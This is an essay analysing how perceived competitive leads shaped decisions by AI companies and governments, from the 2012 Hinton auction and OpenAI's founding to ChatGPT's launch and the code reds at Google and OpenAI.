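In the summer of 2017, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project", according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. He said OpenAI would need billions in public money to match it. Asked for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at several later meetings, and after one he promised to send proof, which never came. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that officials found no sign of such a project, and that one of them concluded "it was just being used as a sales pitch." Altman replied that he did not recall describing Beijing's efforts "in exactly this way".

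China published its actual plan that same summer, a public list of tasks and industry targets from the State Council. Someone who had heard only rumours of it might have imagined something like a Manhattan Project, but officials who checked could tell the difference, so Altman's claim failed as a lead signal.

OpenAI's leaders considered a bolder plan in the same year. Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* cites a New Yorker report that Greg Brockman, a cofounder, mused about starting a bidding war for the company's technology among powers such as China and Russia. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called the idea a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would have to pay, because not paying would become "kind of dangerous". In the terms used here, OpenAI would have sold each government protection from a perceived lead that OpenAI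 itself had created. The leaders dropped the plan after employees talked of quitting. Brockman says he was not serious, and the company calls this account of the discussions "ridiculous", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*. In a WNYC Studios interview, *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz pointed out that Altman had used the Manhattan Project comparison since at least 2015, with China as the enemy when he was discussing national security and Google when he was discussing business.

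By 2025, AI executives were warning about China publicly, not just in private to intelligence officials. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". The ad included a code linking to a letter with a five-point plan. Michael Kratsios, one of the administration's senior technology officials, had been a managing director at Scale AI.

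Companies have used competition with China as an argument against regulation since at least 2018. That year Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the AI Action Plan and tied every request to it, including looser copyright rules for training data. Politicians of both parties use similar language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both said that America had to win against China.

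Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, later said R1 showed that the president had been right to revoke it. But Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, so R1 could only have been a justification after the fact.

The race with China has also been used to justify opposite policies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that America must deny China chips because China could otherwise overtake it. Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology everywhere, and David Sacks agreed, since he wanted the world to run on American hardware and software. Each company benefits from the policy it supports, as tighter controls hamper Anthropic's Chinese rivals and looser ones let Nvidia sell more chips. Samm Sacks told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: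 "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." People can sincerely disagree about how to win a race, but when the same belief about China leads each speaker to the policy that suits them, the belief probably has little influence on which policy they choose.

### Is China racing to AGI?

In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence "threadbare". The recommendation makes most sense if China is trying to acquire AGI first, but a number of specialists think it isn't.

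Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is near, and that its leaders have not made it a national target. The government wants diffusion, meaning the spread of AI through factories, hospitals and public services, to help an economy that can no longer rely on cheap exports. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. The government has also not moved to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state programme to build AGI would need. On this view, American companies are racing to AGI against one another rather than against China.

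Much of this case comes from a small circle. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the essay with Loke, cowrote the paper on which Transformer based its article, and is the source for Rendall and colleagues' statement that US-associated actors built the race narrative almost entirely by themselves. Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded two of the think tanks whose influence the article describes. The case does have independent support. Di, who wants China to win, says that Americans seek a sudden enlightenment of machines while Chinese companies behave like skilled craftsmen, improving AI one trade at a time. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026), by two writers who worry about China, concludes that China may be years ahead in deployment. It counts 18 fully automated port terminals there, with 27 more under construction. American officials will think China is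 behind if they look at its models, but may think it leads if they look at its ports.

China's restraint may not be voluntary, which weakens the case that it is not racing to build AGI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it would make no sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scale. If so, China might lack an AGI project because of the 2022 chip controls, and could start one if it had more chips. The best evidence against this is that Beijing made its labs ask permission to buy the H200, a better chip than they had. A government that thought it was in a sprint for superintelligence would be unlikely to do that, though it might if it cared more about the industry it would have in ten years than about the models it could have next year.

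Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, do say that they aim to build AGI. Their budgets are small by American standards. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. They may also mean something slightly different by the term, since the Chinese for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and several prominent Chinese scientists think it will require machines with bodies. The government's language has moved a little. Its 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, undertakes to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That commits it to little, but a year earlier its plans for AI+ didn't mention AGI at all.

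China's intentions can also change faster than power stations can be built. Graylin, who thinks Washington has misread China, accepts that the state can direct its companies when it sees a critical interest, and notes that it has recently pushed leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips. Klaassen and McDonald think China could build the world's largest data centres more quickly and cheaply than anyone else. In 2024 it generated more electricity than the United States, the European Union and India combined, and its main constraint is a shortage of chips.

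The effect of a Chinese decision to race depends on the gap between American and Chinese models, which has shrunk. In the spring of 2026, Graylin estimated that the best Chinese models were two to three months behind the best American ones, down from a gap of 12 to 14 months. In December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. These figures compare released models, so they exclude any that American labs are keeping back. If the estimates are roughly right, Washington would have much less warning of a Chinese decision to race than it would have had in 2022.

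## Research papers and private knowledge among labs before ChatGPT

American and Chinese officials judged each other mostly from plans and speeches. Researchers at rival companies knew more about each other, because until a few years ago they published their methods, met at the same conferences and often changed employers. The public barely noticed the signals that alarmed these researchers, but two American lawsuits later revealed what some of their bosses wrote at the time. This is better evidence than any available about AlphaGo's effect on the Chinese government.

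### The auction of 2012

In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students published a paper about a neural network that recognised objects in photographs more accurately than any earlier system. Most researchers had given up on neural networks by 2000. Metz (2021) reports in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* that Kai Yu, a researcher at Baidu, emailed Hinton within days and told Baidu's leaders to recruit him as fast as they could. A Baidu vice-president promptly offered the three men $12 million for a few years' work.

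Hinton asked whether he could look for other offers. He founded a company with three employees and no products, and that December he auctioned it by email from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then two years old, took part. Bidders had an hour to beat the last offer by at least $1 million. DeepMind could offer only shares and soon dropped out, and Microsoft left for good at about $22 million. Google and Baidu kept bidding until the price reached $44 million, when Hinton stopped the auction and chose Google.

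The paper clearly triggered Baidu's first offer to its authors, which came days later. But Baidu wasn't reacting to a perceived lead, since no rival company owned the method yet. The auction was more of a lead signal. Hinton kept the bidders' names secret, but each could see that someone else thought deep learning was worth tens of millions of dollars, and Yu believed the bidding had convinced his superiors of the field's importance. Metz calls the auction a "starting gun", though he wrote that in 2021, with hindsight. Google was already recruiting AI researchers. Peter Norvig, its research director, told MIT Technology Review that Google had attracted Hinton by offering to let him run models 100 times bigger than anyone else's.

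### Google buys DeepMind

DeepMind published a paper on a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from experience alone. The company had about 50 employees and nothing to sell. In January 2014 Google confirmed that it had bought DeepMind, and *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) gave the reported price as $400 million to $500 million, or at least $8 million per employee.

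Fortune's *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (2014) described DeepMind's Atari paper as "a window into its progress" and wrote of a new arms race among internet companies. Google declined to explain why it bought DeepMind, and no document from inside the company shows that the paper prompted the purchase. Google had already paid $44 million for Hinton's company, so it probably would have bought more deep-learning talent even without the paper. The paper may have influenced which company it chose and what it paid.

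### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

The effect of Google's position on other people is better documented. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk answered that it was probably worth a conversation, and they founded OpenAI that December. *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* collects these emails from Musk's later lawsuit and from OpenAI's blog posts. Each side in the lawsuit had an interest in which emails came out, but Altman and Musk could not have known in 2015 that their emails would end up in court.

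Musk worried about Google's aims as well as its position. Field (2026), in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, describes an email in which he suggested calling the new lab "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He later told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that Larry Page, Google's cofounder, had not taken AI safety seriously enough. One commenter on the email archive suspects that Musk would have found fault with whoever was ahead, because people like him want to do the most important thing themselves. The emails don't rule that out, but they do show that fear of Google shaped particular decisions.

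Altman's team planned to announce $100 million in funding for OpenAI. Musk told them to say $1 billion, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had hired. He asked Musk to let him raise salaries, and the next day each member of the founding team got a raise of $100,000 a year. The rumour almost certainly triggered the raises, whether or not it was true.

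Two months later Musk wrote that he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Overestimating a rival does fairly little harm when a lab is deciding what to pay researchers, but much more when the lab responds by dropping safety tests.

On 21 July 2017, the day after China's State Council released its national AI plan, Musk sent his OpenAI colleagues a New York Times story about it and warned that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. "Maybe another reason to change course," he added. He probably meant giving up OpenAI's nonprofit status, which the founders were already considering. Eight days earlier, Greg Brockman had reported that Musk thought a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure.

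### Counting papers

On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who led AI work at Tesla, sent Musk a chart of how many papers each institution had submitted to a leading deep-learning conference. Google had 83 submissions, while the next institutions, all universities, had 20 to 30 each. Karpathy warned that the count was an imperfect measure, since some companies cared less about publishing. Forty-two minutes later Musk forwarded the chart to OpenAI's other leaders and told them OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

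He probably didn't reach that conclusion in 42 minutes. In the same email he complained about how others had managed OpenAI and said this was why he had been distant for months. The previous September he had broken off talks about a new company after Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Hinton's two students, objected that he might end up with absolute control. The chart gave him an opportunity to press for a decision. The next day he endorsed Karpathy's suggestion that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, and in February he left the board. If he did believe the chart, he reacted as Haotian Ding's model predicts a laggard will when it thinks the leader is out of reach, by giving up on the race, or at least on OpenAI's part in it.

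In December 2018, Elon Musk put OpenAI's chances of being relevant without a dramatic change in resources at "0%. Not 1%." and said it needed billions of dollars a year. He was right about the money, which OpenAI went on to raise. In 2022, its release of ChatGPT alarmed Google.

### Microsoft and the model it couldn't copy

Much of that money came from Microsoft. On 12 June 2019 Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, sent Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates an email titled "Thoughts on OpenAI". The email became public on 30 April 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google, with most of its four pages blacked out (Nadella and Scott, 2019).

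Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, competed over who could produce the most impressive "game-playing stunt". He changed his mind when they used the same computing infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily replicate. AlphaGo's games had impressed Chinese officials, but Scott was alarmed by language models that most people had never heard of.

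Google had published the design of BERT, its model for understanding text, but Microsoft's engineers still needed about six months to train the large version because their systems weren't up to it. Google had already had the model for at least six months before that, so Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, reckoned that it had had a year to put BERT into its products and start on something bigger. In Microsoft's tests of competitors' products, Google Search's score on one question-answering measure had just jumped by 10 percentage points, which Scott saw as a result of that work. He wrote that he had become "very, very worried" and that "we are multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale".

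Scott was arguing for a large investment, so he had a reason to exaggerate the gap. But he probably wasn't exaggerating when he admitted that his own engineers had spent half a year on a published method. His estimate is also better grounded than a chart of conference papers, because his team had tried to do what Google had done and tracked how long it took.

Nadella replied the same day that it was a "very good email that explains, why I want us to do this", and copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. Forty days later Microsoft (2019) announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider.

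Confino (2024) wrote that the email exchange "would ultimately kick-start" Microsoft's investment in AI. Business Insider (2024) more cautiously wrote that the worries may have spurred it. The email can't have started the deal. Microsoft had offered OpenAI cheap computing in 2016. In December 2018, Altman told Musk he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft from Google, which OpenAI was meant to counterbalance. By March 2019 he was discussing a multibillion-dollar investment with someone he didn't name. Nadella's reply shows that he wanted the deal before he read Scott's explanation.

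But Scott was worried before he wrote the email. His worry grew while he investigated the gap with Google, and he could have told Nadella about it during the winter. So fear of Google may have triggered the investment even though the email did not. The redacted pages might settle the question.

### GPT-3 and the models that followed

In May 2020 OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model, which is a program that learns to predict the next words of a text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, about 500 times as many as the BERT model that had delayed Microsoft. The researchers showed that such a model could translate, answer questions or do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. They also showed that models kept improving as they grew. A rival could now expect a bigger model to work better before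 spending millions of dollars to train one.

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier (2022) studied nine large language models, including GPT-3, and found that computing power was a significant barrier to building them, while free software tools and publicity about GPT-3 sped up development. According to a summary from Rethink Priorities, the think tank that published the study, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's release. DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, so for a year outsiders would have thought OpenAI's lead was larger than it was. Meta released a deliberate replica of GPT-3 in May 2022. By one estimate, Meta's final training run cost $1.7 million and OpenAI's cost $12 million.

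Several Chinese labs responded to GPT-3 with larger models. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, examined 26 Chinese models from 2020 to 2022. Huawei and its partners released a model with 207 billion parameters in April 2021. The server maker Inspur released one with 245 billion in October, and Baidu released one with 260 billion in December.

Parameter counts made some Chinese labs look closer to OpenAI than they were. Huawei's team stopped training early and used only about a fifth as much computing as OpenAI had used for GPT-3, while Inspur used slightly more than OpenAI. For two years labs competed partly on parameter counts, which GPT-3 had made famous. In 2022 DeepMind's paper on its Chinchilla model showed that extra training data may matter as much as extra size, and labs lost some of their interest in building ever larger models.

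The most famous Chinese answer came from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit sponsored by the science ministry and the city of Beijing. More than 100 scientists worked on the first version of its Wu Dao project, which Synced (2021) covered that March. Wu Dao 2.0 followed that summer with a reported 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, and Western outlets ran headlines calling it "bigger, stronger, faster AI from China". Ding and Xiao think the coverage was overblown. Wu Dao 2.0 was a family of separate models for text, images and other tasks, and nobody had published a paper that clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter one, so its abilities were hard to judge.

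### Imitation or fear

A lab can copy another lab's method without fearing that lab. In Eye on AI's *Wudao 2.0* (2022), Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led Wu Dao, described the project mostly as imitation. He said he had the idea in 2018, but the project officially began in autumn 2020, a few months after the GPT-3 paper. "Stage one we follow GPT-3," he said. After that, he hoped to match OpenAI and eventually build the best model. He also said that his team was still learning from American and European experts and that its science was for the whole world.

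Tang's team also released a lot of its work, which frightened competitors seldom do. When Google published a paper on a technique for splitting a model into specialised parts, the team had already written similar code and lost its chance to be first. It responded with ordinary scientific rivalry, releasing a faster version for anyone to use.

Others at the academy sounded more worried. OpenAI did not offer GPT-3 in China, and in an official video one BAAI expert warned that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade". He compared training large models to an arms race and said BAAI had a "duty" to release its own. Ding and Xiao found similar language across Chinese media, and companies advertised their use of Chinese chips and software. Yet developers still mostly bought American chips, and only three of the 26 projects explicitly said they had trained their models without Nvidia's.

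GPT-3 seems to have sped up the Chinese labs' work on large models. Tang already wanted a very large model, and Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, found that most early followers elsewhere matched GPT-3 by making small changes to existing methods, so they might have got there in time without it. The GPT-3 paper showed them that the expense was worthwhile. Fear of exclusion seems to have influenced which chips and software Chinese developers wanted to use more than whether they built large models.

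### Why papers give away a lead

Rivals learn what a company's product can do when it launches, but from a paper they can also learn how it was done, which helps them close the gap the paper reveals. A paper can also reassure people. If Alder, the imaginary lab with the record mathematics score, had published its method, Birch's managers would have seen the months of tuning for a single test and would have had no reason to cut their own safety testing. Wu Dao 2.0 worked the other way, since the academy announced an enormous parameter count without a paper that would have let anyone check it.

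Karpathy made the commercial argument against publishing on the night after he sent Musk the chart. He wrote that others could rebuild any published improvement almost immediately, so an outmatched lab that published its work might be helping Google "for free". The six months Microsoft spent on BERT suggest that rebuilding takes longer than he thought. Engineers who know the method still need the machines and the skill to run them. Publishing a method therefore helps a rich lab that is behind much more than a poor one, and OpenAI was poor and behind when Karpathy wrote.

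OpenAI's founders expected from the start to publish less one day. In January 2016, less than a month after the launch, Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, because someone unscrupulous might otherwise use their work to build an unsafe system. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." Researchers want credit for their discoveries, so a new lab that lets them publish can compete with one that pays more. As late as 2022, *Publication decisions for large language models* still found that researchers at the leading companies had strong incentives to publish details of how they trained their models.

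In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, that the company had tightened its vetting of papers and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher who could not imagine the company now publishing "the transformer papers". Google researchers published the transformer, a neural-network design, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build GPT-3 and ChatGPT, the product that later alarmed Google. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reported the objection that the restrictions would slow down everyone's research.

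DeepMind's tighter publication rules may also have driven some of its researchers away. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported figures from the research firm Zeki showing that, of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous year, a quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers noted that DeepMind's losses had worsened as it tightened the rules, and suggested that the rules had made it less appealing to people who care about research. The timing doesn't prove this, because rivals were bidding hard for AI researchers throughout the period. But if the rules did drive some of them away, the secrecy partly defeated its own purpose, since 60% of those who left took what they knew to three of DeepMind's closest competitors.

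## Product launches, and the code reds at Google and OpenAI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and specialists who had kept up with the papers learned little about the technology from it. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, an improved version of the 2020 model GPT-3 that many OpenAI customers were already using, and Google had a chatbot with similar abilities. Yet within a month Google's founders were back in meetings with its executives, and within four months Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had all released chatbots. A product launch can show rivals how many people want the product, which a paper can't.

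### Why OpenAI hurried

In the autumn of 2022 OpenAI had nearly finished GPT-4, a much stronger model than its existing one, and planned to release it early the next year along with a few chatbots. In mid-November an executive told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks, using the existing model. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a February 2023 New York Times story reprinted by Khaleej Times, reports that some of OpenAI's leaders worried a rival would upstage them by releasing a chatbot before GPT-4 came out. They also hoped that user feedback on the old model would help them improve the new one. Staff updated a chatbot that OpenAI had never released, and launched it thirteen days after the executive's instruction.

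The Times didn't name the rival, but Reuters identified it as Anthropic in a June 2026 investigation that Inside Retail republished. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had considered releasing its chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, until Sam Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. One of them said that suddenly "we got to ship this in two weeks".

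Forbes gave a different account in February 2023, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes. In that version, Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in the autumn to work on assistants for particular fields. They went back to it in November because those assistants hadn't caught on inside the company and because tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had set off a burst of activity in AI. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told CNBC that the executives spent an entire meeting, weeks before the launch, debating whether to release ChatGPT at all, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day*.

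These accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. A company can shelve a product, argue about reviving it, and then hear a rumour that ends the argument. The people who spoke to Reuters were anonymous and were remembering events from three and a half years earlier, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic were fighting over customers and stock-market listings. That would be a weak basis on its own. But the Times had reported the fear of a rival's chatbot within about three months of the launch, so the fear was not something people made up once Anthropic had become famous. (Some of the same people may have talked to both, of course.)

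The rumour probably brought the chatbot's release forward by three or four months. OpenAI could not have built a chatbot from nothing in thirteen days, and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, had already been working on a chat interface. The rumour doesn't seem to have sped up OpenAI's main project, GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 as planned.

OpenAI was right that Anthropic had a chatbot. Anthropic disclosed in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. If that is accurate, OpenAI's leaders misjudged Anthropic's intentions and hurried to beat a launch that it may never have scheduled.

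The effect of the hurry on caution is harder to establish. Customers were already using GPT-3.5, which is presumably why OpenAI didn't publish detailed safety tests for ChatGPT as it later did for GPT-4. But many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't notice the launch, according to a report in The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quotes. Helen Toner, then a director, testified in Musk's lawsuit in 2026 that OpenAI's board learned of the launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). Another former director, Shivon Zilis, said the board "voiced extreme concern" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). A third, Tasha McCauley, also testified that Altman hadn't told the board (*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*).

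None of the three is neutral. Toner and McCauley voted to fire Altman in 2023, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Their accounts agree, but haste may not be why the board wasn't told. OpenAI's executives called ChatGPT a "low-key research preview" and may not have thought it worth a message to the board.

### Google's hundred days

ChatGPT threatened Google's $149 billion search business because people could ask a chatbot a question instead of searching. Less than two weeks after the launch, Google executives, including Jeff Dean, the head of research, met to review the company's AI products. In December Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, declared a "code red", according to a January 2023 New York Times story that Deccan Herald reprinted. In a company, a code red is an emergency order that moves staff and money to meet a threat. Google's founders,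 Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had been largely absent since 2019, but that month they met with executives several times and approved plans to add more chatbot features to search. WIRED later reported that Google gave Sissie Hsiao, a vice-president, a hundred days to build a rival to ChatGPT.

Search Engine Journal quotes Pichai as saying "I did not issue a code red", though he confirmed that he was pushing teams to move urgently. Someone below him may have used the phrase first. The label matters little, because Google's actions are better documented.

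By January, Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features, according to a slide presentation seen by the Times. Many of the products had nothing to do with chatbots. They included a wallpaper maker for Google's phones, an application for viewing shoes in 3D and the third version of AI Test Kitchen, an app that already let the public try prototypes. Google intended several of them for its May conference. ChatGPT at most sped up work on products like these, and the code red may have done little more than relabel existing plans. But it is hard to think of anything other than ChatGPT that would have brought the founders back that month, after they had left search to others for three years.

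Google also changed how it published research. In February 2023, according to the Washington Post report *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, Dean told the research division that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. From then on, Google would share papers only after it had turned the work into products. Dean's division had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. Google DeepMind's later embargo on some papers therefore continued a retreat from open publication that began within three months of ChatGPT's release.

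On 6 February Google announced a chatbot called Bard. In Google's own demonstration, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years before Webb was launched. The next day Microsoft showed a new version of its Bing search engine with a model related to ChatGPT built in. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019 partly out of fear of Google, and it was now using OpenAI's work to put pressure on Google. Google opened Bard to the public in March, around the end of the hundred days.

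In the US government's antitrust case against Google over search, Justice Department lawyer David Dahlquist suggested in court that Google had hurried Bard out after Microsoft's announcement. Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice-president for search, admitted under oath that Bard had given a wrong answer at its unveiling but denied that it had been "rushed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023).

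The dates help her a little. Google announced Bard a day before Microsoft's event but waited about six weeks to release it, which a company in a panic would not do. But the press had been reporting Microsoft's plans for Bing since January, so Google could have known the event was coming. Pichai's comments in 2025 are ambiguous too. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, quotes him as saying that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". If he meant a few months after ChatGPT's launch, Bard came out about when it would have anyway, but if he meant a few months after Bard's, Google launched it months early. He added that in late 2022 Google's chatbot "still had a lot of issues", and the telescope error suggests that some of them remained in February.

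Both sides in the Google search antitrust trial had reasons for how they explained the company's earlier slowness in releasing generative AI. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) explains that the Justice Department, which had to show harm to consumers, argued that Google had been far ahead in generative AI and had held the technology back to protect its search monopoly. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified that releasing it had been "not quite yet responsible" because the models made false and toxic statements. This left Google in the awkward position of telling the court both that its chatbots had not been ready for the public and that it had not hurried when it released one.

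The Justice Department's account of the timing also has a weakness. It said that Google hesitated until Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and its plans for Bing became public, and then declared a code red. But Microsoft's $10 billion deal came in January 2023, and the founders' meetings were the previous December, so ChatGPT alone seems to have been enough to prompt the code red.

The evidence on safety review is limited. For chatbot search, Google's slides listed getting facts right and ensuring safety as priorities. For other products they set a lower standard, under which the company would try to curb hate, danger and misinformation but did not commit to preventing them. Because Google's staff wrote the slides for internal use, they are good evidence of the company's standard in January 2023, but they don't establish what it had been in November. For that, we have to rely on press reports that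 Google created a "green lane" to speed products through review. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) cites the green lane as an example of how competitors reacted to ChatGPT. Reid could still be right about Bard, since a company can review its most visible product carefully while speeding image tools through review.

### A lead in users

Google's researchers had invented the transformer, and by 2022 the company was letting a small number of people try LaMDA, a chatbot that could rival ChatGPT. Raghavan told the court that Google had been keeping such technology "behind the covers" while it gradually developed it. Google was not years behind OpenAI, whereas Microsoft had believed in 2019 that it was years behind Google. Google's executives had a fairly accurate picture of what each company could build.

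They misjudged how many people would want a chatbot that often got things wrong. That was a reasonable mistake in the autumn of 2022. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier, and in November Meta withdrew another language model, Galactica, after three days. OpenAI's employees made the same mistake. Some bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Brockman announced a million users after five days, and after two months ChatGPT had more than 30 million.

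Google also had more to lose from errors. Pichai said in 2025 that people would not have been comfortable with Google releasing such a product in the state it was in. Altman called ChatGPT "incredibly limited" and warned people not to rely on it for anything important, and they kept using it. That warning would have sounded odd from Google, whose business is finding correct answers. So even if Google had foreseen how much the public wanted a chatbot, it might still have waited for another company to release one first.

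In early 2023, OpenAI had a real lead in users, along with the feedback they supplied. Altman seems to have been wary of advertising it. When Brockman tweeted in December 2022 that ChatGPT had reached two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet and told him it was unwise to publicise such rapid growth, according to two people who saw the exchange. People familiar with his views told the Times that he feared hype would provoke regulators or inflate expectations for later models. He may also have been thinking of rivals, but by then Google was already holding emergency meetings.

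OpenAI's lead in users lasted much longer than any technical lead of the period. In late 2025 Google's Gemini app had 650 million monthly users, while ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Google took about three years to get that close, and it needed both its search engine and a model that could compete with OpenAI's best.

### OpenAI's turn

On 18 November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 and put it into its search engine the same day, its fastest such rollout yet. Altman warned his staff of "rough vibes" and "temporary economic headwinds". On 1 December he declared a code red in a memo, writing that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT". He asked for a "surge" of work on the chatbot and delayed other projects, including advertising and autonomous AI agents, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

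According to press reports, Altman also told employees in the memo that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and that it beat Gemini 3 in the company's own tests. If he believed that, he was declaring an emergency while thinking that OpenAI's best unreleased model was ahead of Google's best released one. He might have been reassuring worried staff, or investors, since memos like this tend to leak and OpenAI was hoping to raise another $100 billion. But his worry also makes sense if he thought OpenAI had the better model, because OpenAI, like Google in 2022, was afraid of losing customers. Google could put a model in front of billions of people overnight, and Altman admitted in the memo that ChatGPT still needed major improvements.

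OpenAI released the model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's executives denied having rushed it. They are almost certainly right about the model's development. Its training data ran to the end of August, long before Gemini 3 came out, and it scored about three times as high as its predecessor on a test of abstract visual puzzles, which is not the kind of gain a team makes in ten days. If Altman was already announcing the release week in the memo, the memo can't have determined it. The launch of Gemini 3 might have, since it came more than three weeks before GPT-5.2, long enough for OpenAI to bring a nearly finished model forward. The executives' denial is the only evidence on whether that happened.

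GPT-5.2 turned out to be level with Gemini 3 rather than ahead. Both models scored 73 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from ten benchmarks, and they also tied on its coding index. Altman's claim could still have been true of OpenAI's internal tests, but it illustrates how little weight a company's private comparison with a rival deserves, even when it is shared only with staff.

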